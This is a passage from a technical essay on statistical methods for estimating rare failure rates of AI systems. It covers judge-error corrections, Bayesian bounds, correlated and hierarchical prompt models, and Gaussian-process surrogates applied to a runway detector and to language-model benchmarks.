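Even if the system never fails, the judge still flags $1 - Sp$ of its outputs. This false-alarm rate is a floor under the rates that the judge can report. Solving for $R$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

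$$R = \frac{q - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' outputs. The paper estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a smaller set of outputs that people have also labeled.

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 runs, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable outputs. The flagged share is 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate. The correction recovers the right answer:

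$$R = \frac{0.0109 - 0.01}{0.89} \approx 0.001$$

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the specificity. If it is 99%, an estimate from 1,000 acceptable outputs has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a standard error of 0.37 percentage points for the corrected rate of 0.1%, so the data are compatible with no failures. Reducing the standard error of the specificity to 0.01 percentage points would take about a million human labels.

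The correction can also give a negative rate, when the share of outputs the judge flags is below its estimated false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity on 94 labeled pairs was 96.8%, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

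For rare failures, having people read everything the judge flags usually takes less work. In the example, they would read 109 outputs and confirm 9 failures, which removes the floor. This is harder in a live product with heavy traffic. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated judges at the education company MagicSchool, where a false-alarm rate as low as 1% could bury the real failures and overwhelm the analysts. Evaluators can also use a program to check anything precisely defined, as the parser did in the token-comparison example. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted scope, reports the violations that a program can verify as a lower bound and treats the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis.

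Reading the flagged outputs does not reveal the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that the judge of a commercial transaction agent caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The judge reported no failures in one batch, and the study concludes that such a result cannot bound the true failure rate without independent human labels.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labeled outputs as on the rest. This assumption can fail badly, as Broadwater and Broadwater's results show. One of them labeled 200 AIRBench responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80%. The judge flagged 76% of the human-labeled failures, and 81% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable responses, or 16%. But on the full benchmark it flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses,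 so its false-alarm rate there must be far below 16%. The labeled set probably contained a much larger share of borderline responses than the full benchmark.

False alarms could also have inflated the number of prompts that appeared to fail. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag 14% of prompts that always get safe responses at least once in 150 runs. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's prompts that had passed all five of their first runs and then failed in the longer experiment. For Gemma, however, the corresponding figure was only 3.8%, so the false-alarm rate on those prompts was at most about one in 4,000. If the judge is equally accurate on both models' responses, false alarms explain at most a quarter of the new failures found for Qwen.

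### Updating the rate from run counts

Suppose now that the judge is reliable, and the evaluator draws $n$ requests independently from the input distribution, runs each once and counts $k$ failures. The likelihood of a failure rate $R$ is proportional to

$$R^k (1-R)^{n-k}$$

The most convenient prior has the same form. It is the beta distribution, written $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, with a density proportional to $R^{a-1}(1-R)^{b-1}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a beta distribution:

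$$R \mid k, n \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + n - k)$$

The prior behaves like $a$ earlier failures and $b$ earlier successes, and the posterior mean is $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$. The update needs no forward model, Markov chain or surrogate. The evaluator can update after every result and stop at any point without invalidating the posterior.

Two priors are common when the evaluator knows little. The uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, $\text{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. It comes from a rule designed to give equivalent answers whether the analyst works with the rate or, say, its logarithm.

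With a uniform prior and no failures, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds $u$ is $(1-u)^{n+1}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior has no such simple formula, but its bound is about 6.4 in 10,000.

| Failures in 3,000 runs | 95% upper bound, uniform prior | 95% upper bound, Jeffreys prior |
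|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 0.64 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 5.6 in 1,000 | 5.4 in 1,000 |

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are ten failures, but it changes the bound by more than a third when there are none. Neither prior describes what most evaluators believe. The uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. Someone testing a carefully trained product would normally think a rate that low is more likely.

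A more optimistic prior can easily dominate the result. If the evaluator counts 10,000 failure-free runs of the previous version as runs of the new one, the bound after 3,000 new runs is 2.3 in 10,000, but most of the evidence for it concerns a different system. A run without a failure carries much less information than the single frequency in the vibration test, which far outweighed its prior.

Bounds on small rates are also expensive. To bound the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with a uniform prior, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $55,000 at the agent leaderboard's average price. If the judge misses some failures, the evaluator has to divide the bound by the share the judge catches. For a judge that catches only a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm, 3,000 runs without a flag put the failure rate below 5 in 1,000 instead of 1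 in 1,000.

### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Most evaluators can't justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the least favorable answer any of them gives. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for safety-critical software.

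Suppose the evaluator is prepared to say only that the failure rate has a probability $\theta$ of being at most some small value $\epsilon$. The evaluator then sees $n$ runs without a failure and wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most $b$, a less demanding target. The worst prior makes the good systems as bad as the statement allows, with all of their probability at $\epsilon$. It puts the rest just above $b$, where a system misses the target but is as likely as possible to pass the test. Bayes' rule then gives

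$$P(R \le b \mid \text{no failures}) = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Take 3,000 runs without a failure, a target of 1 in 1,000 and an $\epsilon$ of 1 in 10,000.

| Prior probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 75% | 98% |

The uniform prior gives 95% for the same data. The conservative result can therefore be higher or lower than the standard one, depending on what the evaluator asserts before seeing the data.

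Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the two approaches on equal terms. They described the uniform prior only by the probability it gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, then looked for the worst prior that matched those probabilities. One claim they considered was that the software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Supporting that claim requires 4,602 failure-free demands with the uniform prior and between about 39,000 and 47,000 with the worst prior, depending on where the ranges are divided. For two similar claims about longer periods, the requirement rises to as much as 52,000.

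A single failure widens the difference. The uniform prior then requires 9,229 demands in total, while the worst priors require about 52,000 to 63,000. If the lower ranges are too wide, no number of successes after a failure is enough. If the evaluator has specified only two ranges, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero.

A result of zero means that nothing the evaluator has said rules out a very unreliable system. Some readers may find this too pessimistic to use, since software that has handled nearly all of its past demands should have some chance of handling the next one. Salako and Muhammad call this objection misguided, because the method can only be as pessimistic as the evaluator's stated beliefs and the data allow.

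That answers the logical complaint but not the practical one. An evaluator who can do only 3,000 runs will never reach 40,000, and no one believes that a failure rate must take one of two or three exact values. The worst prior also changes with the claim, so two conservative results for the same system may rest on incompatible assumptions. The method is most useful for finding how much of a claim depends on the prior. In the table above, 94% confidence requires evidence that, before the runs, there was an even chance the rate was below 1 in 10,000. For a simple protection system in a nuclear plant, that evidence might come from formal analysis of the code. For a language model, it would probably have to come from earlier versions or similar models, but retraining can change how a model behaves.

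### When more successes lower confidence

The calculations so far treat the runs as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. The runs are independent if the two are equal. If the second is 1, every run has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

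Suppose the evaluator is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The table gives the worst-case confidence that the rate meets this target after failure-free runs, first for an evaluator who is certain the runs are independent, then for one who thinks there is a 5% chance they are positively correlated.

| Runs without a failure | Certain of independence | 5% chance of correlation |
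|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 43% |

In the right-hand column, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, even though no run has failed. In the worst case, even a good system fails once in 100,000 runs, so it should have failed about three times by 300,000 runs. The absence of failures then suggests that the test cannot detect them. Salako and Zhao mention that the test cases may be easier than those in real use, or that whatever checks the outputs may be missing failures.

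Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because perfection would also explain an endless run of successes. Salako and Zhao consider the absence of faults plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for an autonomous vehicle that relies on machine learning, and a language model is more like the vehicle. They also find that confidence can recover after a few failures separated by long runs of successes, because the failures show that the test can detect them. An evaluator can get similar evidence by planting known failures among the outputs and checking that the judge flags them.

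### Runs that share a prompt

In AI evaluations, the usual source of correlation is that several runs share a prompt or a scenario. A hierarchical model represents this with a distribution for the prompts and another for the runs of each prompt. Let prompt $i$ have failure probability $p_i$, and let it fail $k_i$ times in $n_i$ runs:

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu s,\; (1-\mu)s\big), \qquad k_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i)$$

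Here $\mu$ is the average failure rate, and $s$ describes how similar the prompts' failure rates are. If $s$ is large, all prompts fail about equally often, while if it is small, most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often. The correlation between two runs of the same prompt is $1/(1+s)$.

Qwen's results on AIRBench show that this statistical model can work well. Matching the 7.5% average and the 771 prompts that failed at least once in five runs gives an $s$ of about 0.59 and a correlation of 0.63. The fitted model predicts that about 1,460 prompts will fail at least once in 150 runs, and 1,554 did.

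Because the correlation is so strong, repeated runs of a prompt add little. If a prompt has already passed $i$ times, its chance of failing next time is $\mu s/(s+i)$, so the second run of a prompt counts for 0.37 as much as a run of a new prompt, and the 30th counts for 0.02. The table shows how this affects the bound obtained from 3,000 runs without a failure, assuming a uniform prior on $\mu$ and failure rates that vary between prompts as much as they do for Qwen.

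| How the 3,000 runs are divided | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, one run each | 1 in 1,000 |
| 600 prompts, 5 runs each | 2.6 in 1,000 |
| 100 prompts, 30 runs each | 10 in 1,000 |
| 30 prompts, 100 runs each | 27 in 1,000 |

An evaluator who ran 100 scenarios 30 times each and quoted the bound for independent runs would therefore overstate the evidence by a factor of ten. The correction depends on $s$, and if nothing has failed, the data contain no information about $s$. The evaluator then has to take a value for $s$ from another system or from more common failures, or use the budget for new prompts wherever these are easy to write.

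When some runs fail, the model estimates $\mu$ and $s$ from all the prompts together and uses them to set the prior for each one. This is called partial pooling, because each prompt's estimate combines its own results with those of the others. For a Qwen prompt that fails in two of five runs, the estimate moves from 40% to 37%, and for one that never fails in five runs, it moves from 0% to 0.8%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that extends this idea to several levels, such as repeated runs within questions, questions within subject areas and subject areas within a benchmark. Luettgau and colleagues warn that models without these levels tend to give overconfident conclusions.

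Giving every prompt its own uniform prior, without pooling, causes a different error. A prompt with no failures in five runs has an estimated failure probability of 1 in 7, or 14%. Averaged over all AIRBench prompts, Qwen's estimated failure rate would be 20% instead of 7.5%. Each prior adds one imaginary failure, and across thousands of prompts these outnumber the real ones.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found the same effect on real data. They ran four sets of adversarial prompts against two small language models, repeating each prompt 25 times. On one set, the simple average success rate was 4% for both models, but putting a separate uniform prior on each prompt's success rate raised the estimate to 7%.

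Different prompts can also be near copies of each other. Llewellyn and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped prompts with similar embeddings. Their method gives all prompts in a group the same success probability and estimates the number of groups from the data. Its average errors on held-out results were 4% to 73% smaller than those of the simpler methods. They concluded that treating all prompts as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

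The grouping can change a comparison between models. On prompts involving terminal control codes, the simple averages were 31% for one model and 21% for the other. With grouping, they were 26% and 24%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from a few types of prompt that appeared many times. But the grouped average gives each group equal weight, which amounts to choosing a new input distribution. If users send one type of request more often than the others, the evaluator should weight the groups by their share of use.

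For the first model, the 95% interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28% after grouping, even though the estimated number of independent samples fell. The narrower interval describes the average over the groups already in the benchmark, which 25 runs per prompt measure well. An interval for a product's failure rate should be wider, because it also has to allow for types of request that the benchmark doesn't contain.

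Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent runs would, especially with agents, so even runs of a single task may not be independent. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared several ways to calculate uncertainty and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark when data were scarce.

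Grouping treats two prompts as either having the same failure probability or being unrelated. Kher and colleagues note that a Gaussian process over the embeddings could represent degrees of similarity instead. They treated prompts as independent because a Gaussian process would need much more computation and further assumptions about how failures on different prompts are related.

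## Fitting a Gaussian process to a learned system

Fitting a Gaussian process requires a meaningful distance between the inputs of different runs. A bridge model has suitable inputs in its stiffnesses and loads, but for a neural network, whose behavior comes from training, the evaluator has to find them. One research team described camera images by two physical quantities. Another compared prompts by their meaning or by how earlier language models had scored on them.

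### A runway detector with two inputs

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds runways in images from an aircraft's front camera. The network is meant to help an autonomous aircraft work out its position while landing. It fails when it misses a runway that is in the image.

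An image has too many pixels to use each one as an input, so the team had a flight simulator, X-Plane, draw each image from two numbers: the glide slope, which is the angle of descent, and the distance to the runway. The glide slope ranged from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For the input distribution, the team assumed that the glide slope was normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that short distances were more likely than long ones.

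This is close to a structural reliability problem, because it has two continuous inputs with a stated distribution and the same input always gives the same result. But a limit state function returns a margin, such as 40 kilonewtons to spare, while the detector returns only a hit or a miss. Moss and colleagues therefore moved the values 0 and 1 slightly inward, converted them to log-odds and fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to those. Converting its predictions back gives a failure probability at every input, and the failure boundary is where this probability equals one half. They used a Matérn kernel that allows much rougher functions than the squared exponential, and fixed its length-scale in advance.

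Each round refits the Gaussian process and then makes three runs, one for each of three rules. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the predicted failure probability, $\hat\sigma(x)$ the surrogate's standard deviation, $p(x)$ the density of the input distribution, $t$ the round number and $\alpha$ a constant.

1. Explore: run the detector where $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$ is largest, which favors inputs that are both uncertain and common in use.
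2. Refine the boundary: run it where $\left[\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)\right]p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$ is largest. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ peaks where the predicted failure probability is one half.
3. Sample the failures: draw an input at random from the region where $\hat f(x) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)$ is at least one half, favoring common inputs and confident predictions of failure.

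The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ makes the first two rules concentrate on common inputs early and spread out later. With $\alpha = 1$, an input a thousand times less common than another has a thousandth of the other's weight in round 1 and 93% of the other's weight in round 100.

Moss and colleagues used a test function with two separate square failure regions and a known failure probability to check what each rule contributes. Every version had 90 runs.

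| Rules used | Runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample the failures | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

A search that only refines the boundary can keep working on one failure region and never find the other. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as all three rules together, but found far fewer failures for developers to study.

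### What 999 simulated landings showed

On the runway detector, the team did 333 rounds, or 999 runs, and 571 of them failed. That 57% is not a failure rate, because the procedure was looking for failures. To estimate the rate, Moss and colleagues used the surrogate to classify every point on a fine grid as a failure or not, and weighted the points by the input distribution:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

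Here $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure at $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The result was 5.8 in 1,000.

Failures at that rate are not very rare. Plain sampling would have found about six in 999 runs, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 41%. Reducing the error to 10% would have taken about 17,000 runs, which is feasible with a fast simulator. The surrogate's estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but nobody knows the true value. An estimate can settle even when the surrogate has missed a failure region, as happened in some of Yeh's tests.

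The best evidence for the method's accuracy comes from test functions with known answers. The team designed one of them to resemble the shape of the detector's failure region. With 999 runs chosen by the three rules, the estimated failure probability was off by 0.7%. With 999 runs from a Latin hypercube, the same Gaussian process classified 99.2% of the input space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 45%. The team also tried the method on a small decision-making task with one input and random outcomes, where the failure probability was about 4 in 10,000 and 9% of the method's runs failed.

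The estimate of 5.8 in 1,000 depends on the assumed input distribution as well as on the surrogate. If the glide slope had a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees instead of 0.5, aircraft would be more than a degree away from the 3-degree slope about twice as often. Recomputing the estimate would take little computation, because the surrogate already covers the whole range and only the weights would change. The simulator is another source of error, which Moss and colleagues suggest checking by flying some of the safe test points and comparing the results. They also mention roll angle, weather, time of day and other runways as inputs to add later, each of which would make the surrogate harder to fit.

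By 2023, engineers were using the method to supplement the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method's main weakness is that the final estimate comes from the surrogate's own classifications. More recent methods, such as Renganathan and Booth's, avoid this. Other researchers have moved on to systems that take text as input.

### A prior made from other models' scores

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) fits Gaussian processes to language models' benchmark scores to estimate a new model's average score from a small number of questions. The score on each question is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. Failure means a wrong answer or, on the safety benchmarks, a judgment that disagrees with human raters.

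Their main version doesn't use the text of the questions at all. If $N$ earlier models have answered the same questions, let $y_{ij}$ be the score of model $i$ on question $j$. The prior mean for a question is the earlier models' average score on it, and the kernel is the covariance of their scores on two questions:

$$\hat\mu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_{ij}, \qquad \hat k_{jl} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (y_{ij}-\hat\mu_j)(y_{il}-\hat\mu_l)$$

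Two questions are therefore close together if the same models tend to fail on both. Suppose four earlier models have answered three questions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Question B | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Question C | fail | pass | fail | pass |

Each question has a prior mean of 0.5. Questions A and B have a covariance of 0.33, and neither has any covariance with C. If a fifth model fails on A and the noise variance is 0.1, its predicted score rises from 0.5 to 0.88 on both A and B, but stays at 0.5 on C.

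The estimate of the overall failure rate is the average prediction over all the questions, including those the new model never answered. This is a form of Bayesian quadrature, which means using a Gaussian process to estimate an average or an integral. With $M$ questions and $t$ runs so far, the estimate $S$ has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mu_t(x_j), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[S] = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,l} k_t(x_j, x_l)$$

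In the example, the estimated failure rate is 0.76 after the failure on A.

The next question to ask is the one that most reduces this variance. Before any runs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.43. Asking A or B would cut it to 0.27, since each is informative about the other, while asking C would cut it only to 0.40. The variance doesn't depend on the answers, so an evaluator can choose all the questions in advance and run them in parallel.

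This kernel can describe a new model only as the average of the earlier ones plus a weighted sum of their deviations from that average. With 15 earlier models, there are only 14 quantities to estimate, even if the benchmark has thousands of questions. A few runs can therefore be enough, provided this form describes the new model well.

When a benchmark is new and has no earlier scores, Huang and colleagues use embeddings of the questions and a Matérn kernel, which treats questions with nearby embeddings as similar. One version uses the embeddings unchanged and starts every question at a failure probability of 0.5. Another first adjusts the embeddings with a small network trained on earlier results.

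### Large savings on familiar benchmarks

This approach needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true average. This headline result comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. The score-based prior often needed only one or two questions. An estimate based on so few questions depends mostly on the prior, so the result largely shows that earlier models were a good guide to this one.

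Huang and colleagues count the questions needed to bring the error down to one point or less, which they can do because they know the full benchmark result. An evaluator who doesn't know it would have to use the Gaussian process's own variance to decide when to stop. The comparison also doesn't count the answers needed to produce the earlier scores. For the math benchmark GSM8K, as the team used it, 15 models each answer 1,319 questions, which makes about 20,000 answers. No new answers are needed if the results already exist, as they often do for public benchmarks, but a company with a private test set would have to produce them.

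With the sample fixed at 1% of the questions, the score-based prior beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error was 0.6 percentage points on a set of law questions, compared with 6.3 for random sampling, and 1.3 on GSM8K, compared with 4.0. On benchmarks treated as new, the unadjusted embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine, and the adjusted ones did so on only four.

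| Benchmark | Random sampling | Earlier models' scores | Embeddings, benchmark treated as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ToxicChat (safety) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| DICES (safety) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |

The figures for random sampling are averages over five trials, while the others come from a single fixed list of questions, so the result of any one comparison may be partly due to chance. The error also varied with the choice of embedding model, from 4.3 to 9.0 points across four models in a separate test on StrategyQA with 50 questions.

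### When the earlier models are a poor guide

The score-based prior can do worse than random sampling when the new model differs from the earlier ones. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, it gave an error of 29.8 points on GSM8K, while random sampling gave 6.3. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 11.6 points with the prior and 7.6 with random sampling. In another test, Huang and colleagues built the prior from only two earlier models. A badly chosen pair could make the error up to 100 times larger than a good pair did.

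The estimate is provably unbiased if the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores. The paper also gives a limit on the estimate's error, but this limit is informative only when there are more earlier models than questions. The experiments did not meet this condition, since they had at most 15 earlier models and at least 700 questions. A developer testing thousands of checkpoints of its own model might meet it.

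To guard against a bad prior, the procedure groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the new model's group. If fewer than three remain, it gives no estimate. Grouping by results on another math benchmark puts Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo outside the main group, so this rule would probably have withheld the two bad estimates above.

In 78 test cases, the rule withheld 17 estimates, and the remaining 61 had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 points when the grouping was used for all 78. But using all the other models, with no grouping and nothing withheld, gave an average error of 2.8 points, so the rule is useful mostly as a warning. A structural engineer deciding which bridges to borrow a prior from can also compare their drawings and materials, but an evaluator has only the models' behavior on other tests.

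### Why one percentage point is too coarse

Suppose a product fails on one request in 10,000. An estimate of zero is then off by only 0.01 percentage points, and an estimate of 0.5%, 50 times too high, is off by less than half a point. A 10% relative error at this rate requires an absolute error of 0.001 points, a thousand times smaller than the target in the ProEval tests. The benchmarks in those tests had between 700 and 2,000 questions, so asking every question once would produce only 0.07 to 0.2 failures on average.

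The score-based prior has a deeper problem with rare failures. If every earlier model passed a question, its prior mean is zero, and so is its covariance with every question, including itself. The formulas then fix the prediction at zero. The procedure never chooses that question because running it cannot reduce the variance, and even an observed failure would not change the estimate. If 15 earlier models each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing a question, all of them would pass it 99.85% of the time. The prior would therefore rule out almost every failure the evaluator was looking for, just as overly tight bounds can rule out the true stiffness.

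Embeddings avoid this, but the starting value of 0.5 causes the opposite error. If the runs provide no information about 1% of requests, those requests alone add 0.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is 50 times the true value. A lower starting value would help, but much of the estimate would then come from the evaluator's assumption.

### Treating pass and fail as Gaussian

A single result can only be 0 or 1, but ProEval models it as a normally distributed measurement of the underlying score. Huang and colleagues chose this because it gives exact formulas for the average and its variance. The approximation may be reasonable for benchmarks with failure rates well away from zero, but it causes at least three problems when failures are rare.

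The model uses the same noise level for every question, but the real noise depends on the failure probability. A pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half the runs fail and 0.01 when one in 10,000 does. With the noise set to 0.5, 3,000 independent runs without a failure give an estimate of 0 ± 1.8 percentage points. Half of this interval is negative, and the upper end is 18 times the bound of 1 in 1,000 that the beta distribution gives. With the noise set to 0.01, a failure is 100 standard deviations from the prediction, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution but should happen once in 10,000 runs.

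The width of the error band also doesn't depend on the results, so 20 passes leave exactly the same uncertainty as ten passes and ten failures on the same questions. With a beta distribution, the 20 passes would give a much narrower range than the mixed results.

Finally, the predictions can fall below zero or above one. Huang and colleagues tried rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before averaging. This keeps the estimate within bounds, but when failures are rare, nearly every prediction is below one half and rounds to zero.

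A Gaussian process classifier, which models pass-or-fail results directly, would be the natural alternative, but its average has no exact formula and must be approximated. In the team's trial, the classifier's error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 6.2 for random sampling, and 5.2 points on the math benchmark SVAMP, compared with 6.5. The team considers this too little evidence to settle how best to use classifiers. Another option is to model log-odds, as Moss and colleagues did, but their detector always gives the same answer for the same image, whereas a language model can pass 150 times on one prompt and then fail.

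### Do similar prompts fail alike?

Any surrogate based on embeddings assumes that prompts with similar meanings have similar failure probabilities. Rewording a request tests this assumption directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 new versions of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the model under test. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each version.

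When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4, an open-weight model, had an estimated 5 in a trillion probability of giving a harmful answer. Rewording the request to ask for ways to belittle someone based on their gender raised the estimate 300 million times, to 1.5 in 1,000. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimate from about 1 in a million to 19%.

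These comparisons use the most harmful of the 25 versions, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. The smallest figures are also impossible to check directly, because at a rate of 5 in a trillion the first failure would take about 200 billion runs on average. But the general effect did appear when Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 100 of the requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the requests in their original wording and to 31% in their most harmful version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11% and 61%.

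Whether this breaks the kernel's assumption depends on the scale. As probabilities, 5 in a trillion and 1.5 in 1,000 differ by only 0.15 percentage points. A surrogate that predicted zero for both would be accurate enough for a benchmark average, but useless for finding a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose users phrase the request about gender in 26 equally common ways, one with a failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000 and the rest as safe as the original. The average failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000, more than ten million times the rate for the original wording.

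A Gaussian process could instead predict the logarithm of the failure probability, just as engineers use one to predict the logarithm of a likelihood. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the failure probability has a standard deviation of 2 across requests, and the evaluator knows the exact probability for one wording of a request. The table shows how precisely the evaluator can then predict the probability for another wording.

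| Correlation between the two wordings | 95% range around the prediction | Average relative to the predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | a factor of 4 either way | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | a factor of 50 either way | 7.5 times |
| 0.5 | a factor of 2,500 either way | 2,800 times |

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The average is higher than the predicted value because a few very dangerous wordings outweigh many safe ones. With weaker correlations, the estimated failure rate would depend mainly on the assumed spread and hardly on the test results. To limit this, an evaluator could test several wordings of each request and add a kernel term for differences the embedding does not capture.

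There is better evidence that similarity helps across different requests. In another part of ProEval, Huang and colleagues used an embedding-based surrogate to pick questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably get wrong. Gemini failed on 48% of the chosen StrategyQA questions, compared with 17% of random ones, and on 30% of the chosen GSM8K questions, compared with 7% of random ones. The surrogate also used earlier models' results, which may explain some of this gain.

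Broadwater and Broadwater tested the idea on failures that a first round of testing had missed. They took the AIRBench prompts that had passed all five of their first runs, ranked them by predicted risk, and measured what share of the top 10% failed at least once in the separate 150-run experiment. The table shows how much higher that share was than the share for randomly chosen prompts.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
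|---|---|---|
| Trained model using embeddings and text features | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |
| Similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40 times | 1.68 times |
| Text features only | 2.48 times | 1.12 times |
| Length of the prompt | 0.82 times | 1.64 times |

Similarity alone did almost as well as the trained model, which supports the kernel's assumption. The model's training data excluded prompts with the same underlying intent as the ones it ranked, so near copies cannot explain its success. Still, for Qwen, simple features such as readability and keywords did slightly better than similarity, and for Gemma, ranking by length came close to it. The top 10% contained only a quarter of the missed failures for Qwen and under a fifth for Gemma. A perfect ranking would have scored 6.2 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma. Broadwater and Broadwater do not treat their scores as calibrated probabilities,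 and they warn that prompts with similar meanings may not, in general, have similar failure probabilities.

A ranking like this is much better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. For Qwen, 41% of the top-ranked tenth of prompts later failed, compared with 13% of the rest. Sampling the two groups separately, with runs divided optimally between them, would estimate the overall share of failing prompts as accurately as random sampling with only about 7% fewer prompts for Qwen and about 2% fewer for Gemma. Dividing the prompts into more groups would save somewhat more. On the runway detector, which has two inputs and clear failure regions, the share of runs that failed was about 100 times what random sampling would have given.

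## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary runs

A few thousand runs will usually contain no failure if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but they can still show how close the model came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of that response, even if the model has never written it. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities therefore has a finer measurement than pass or fail.

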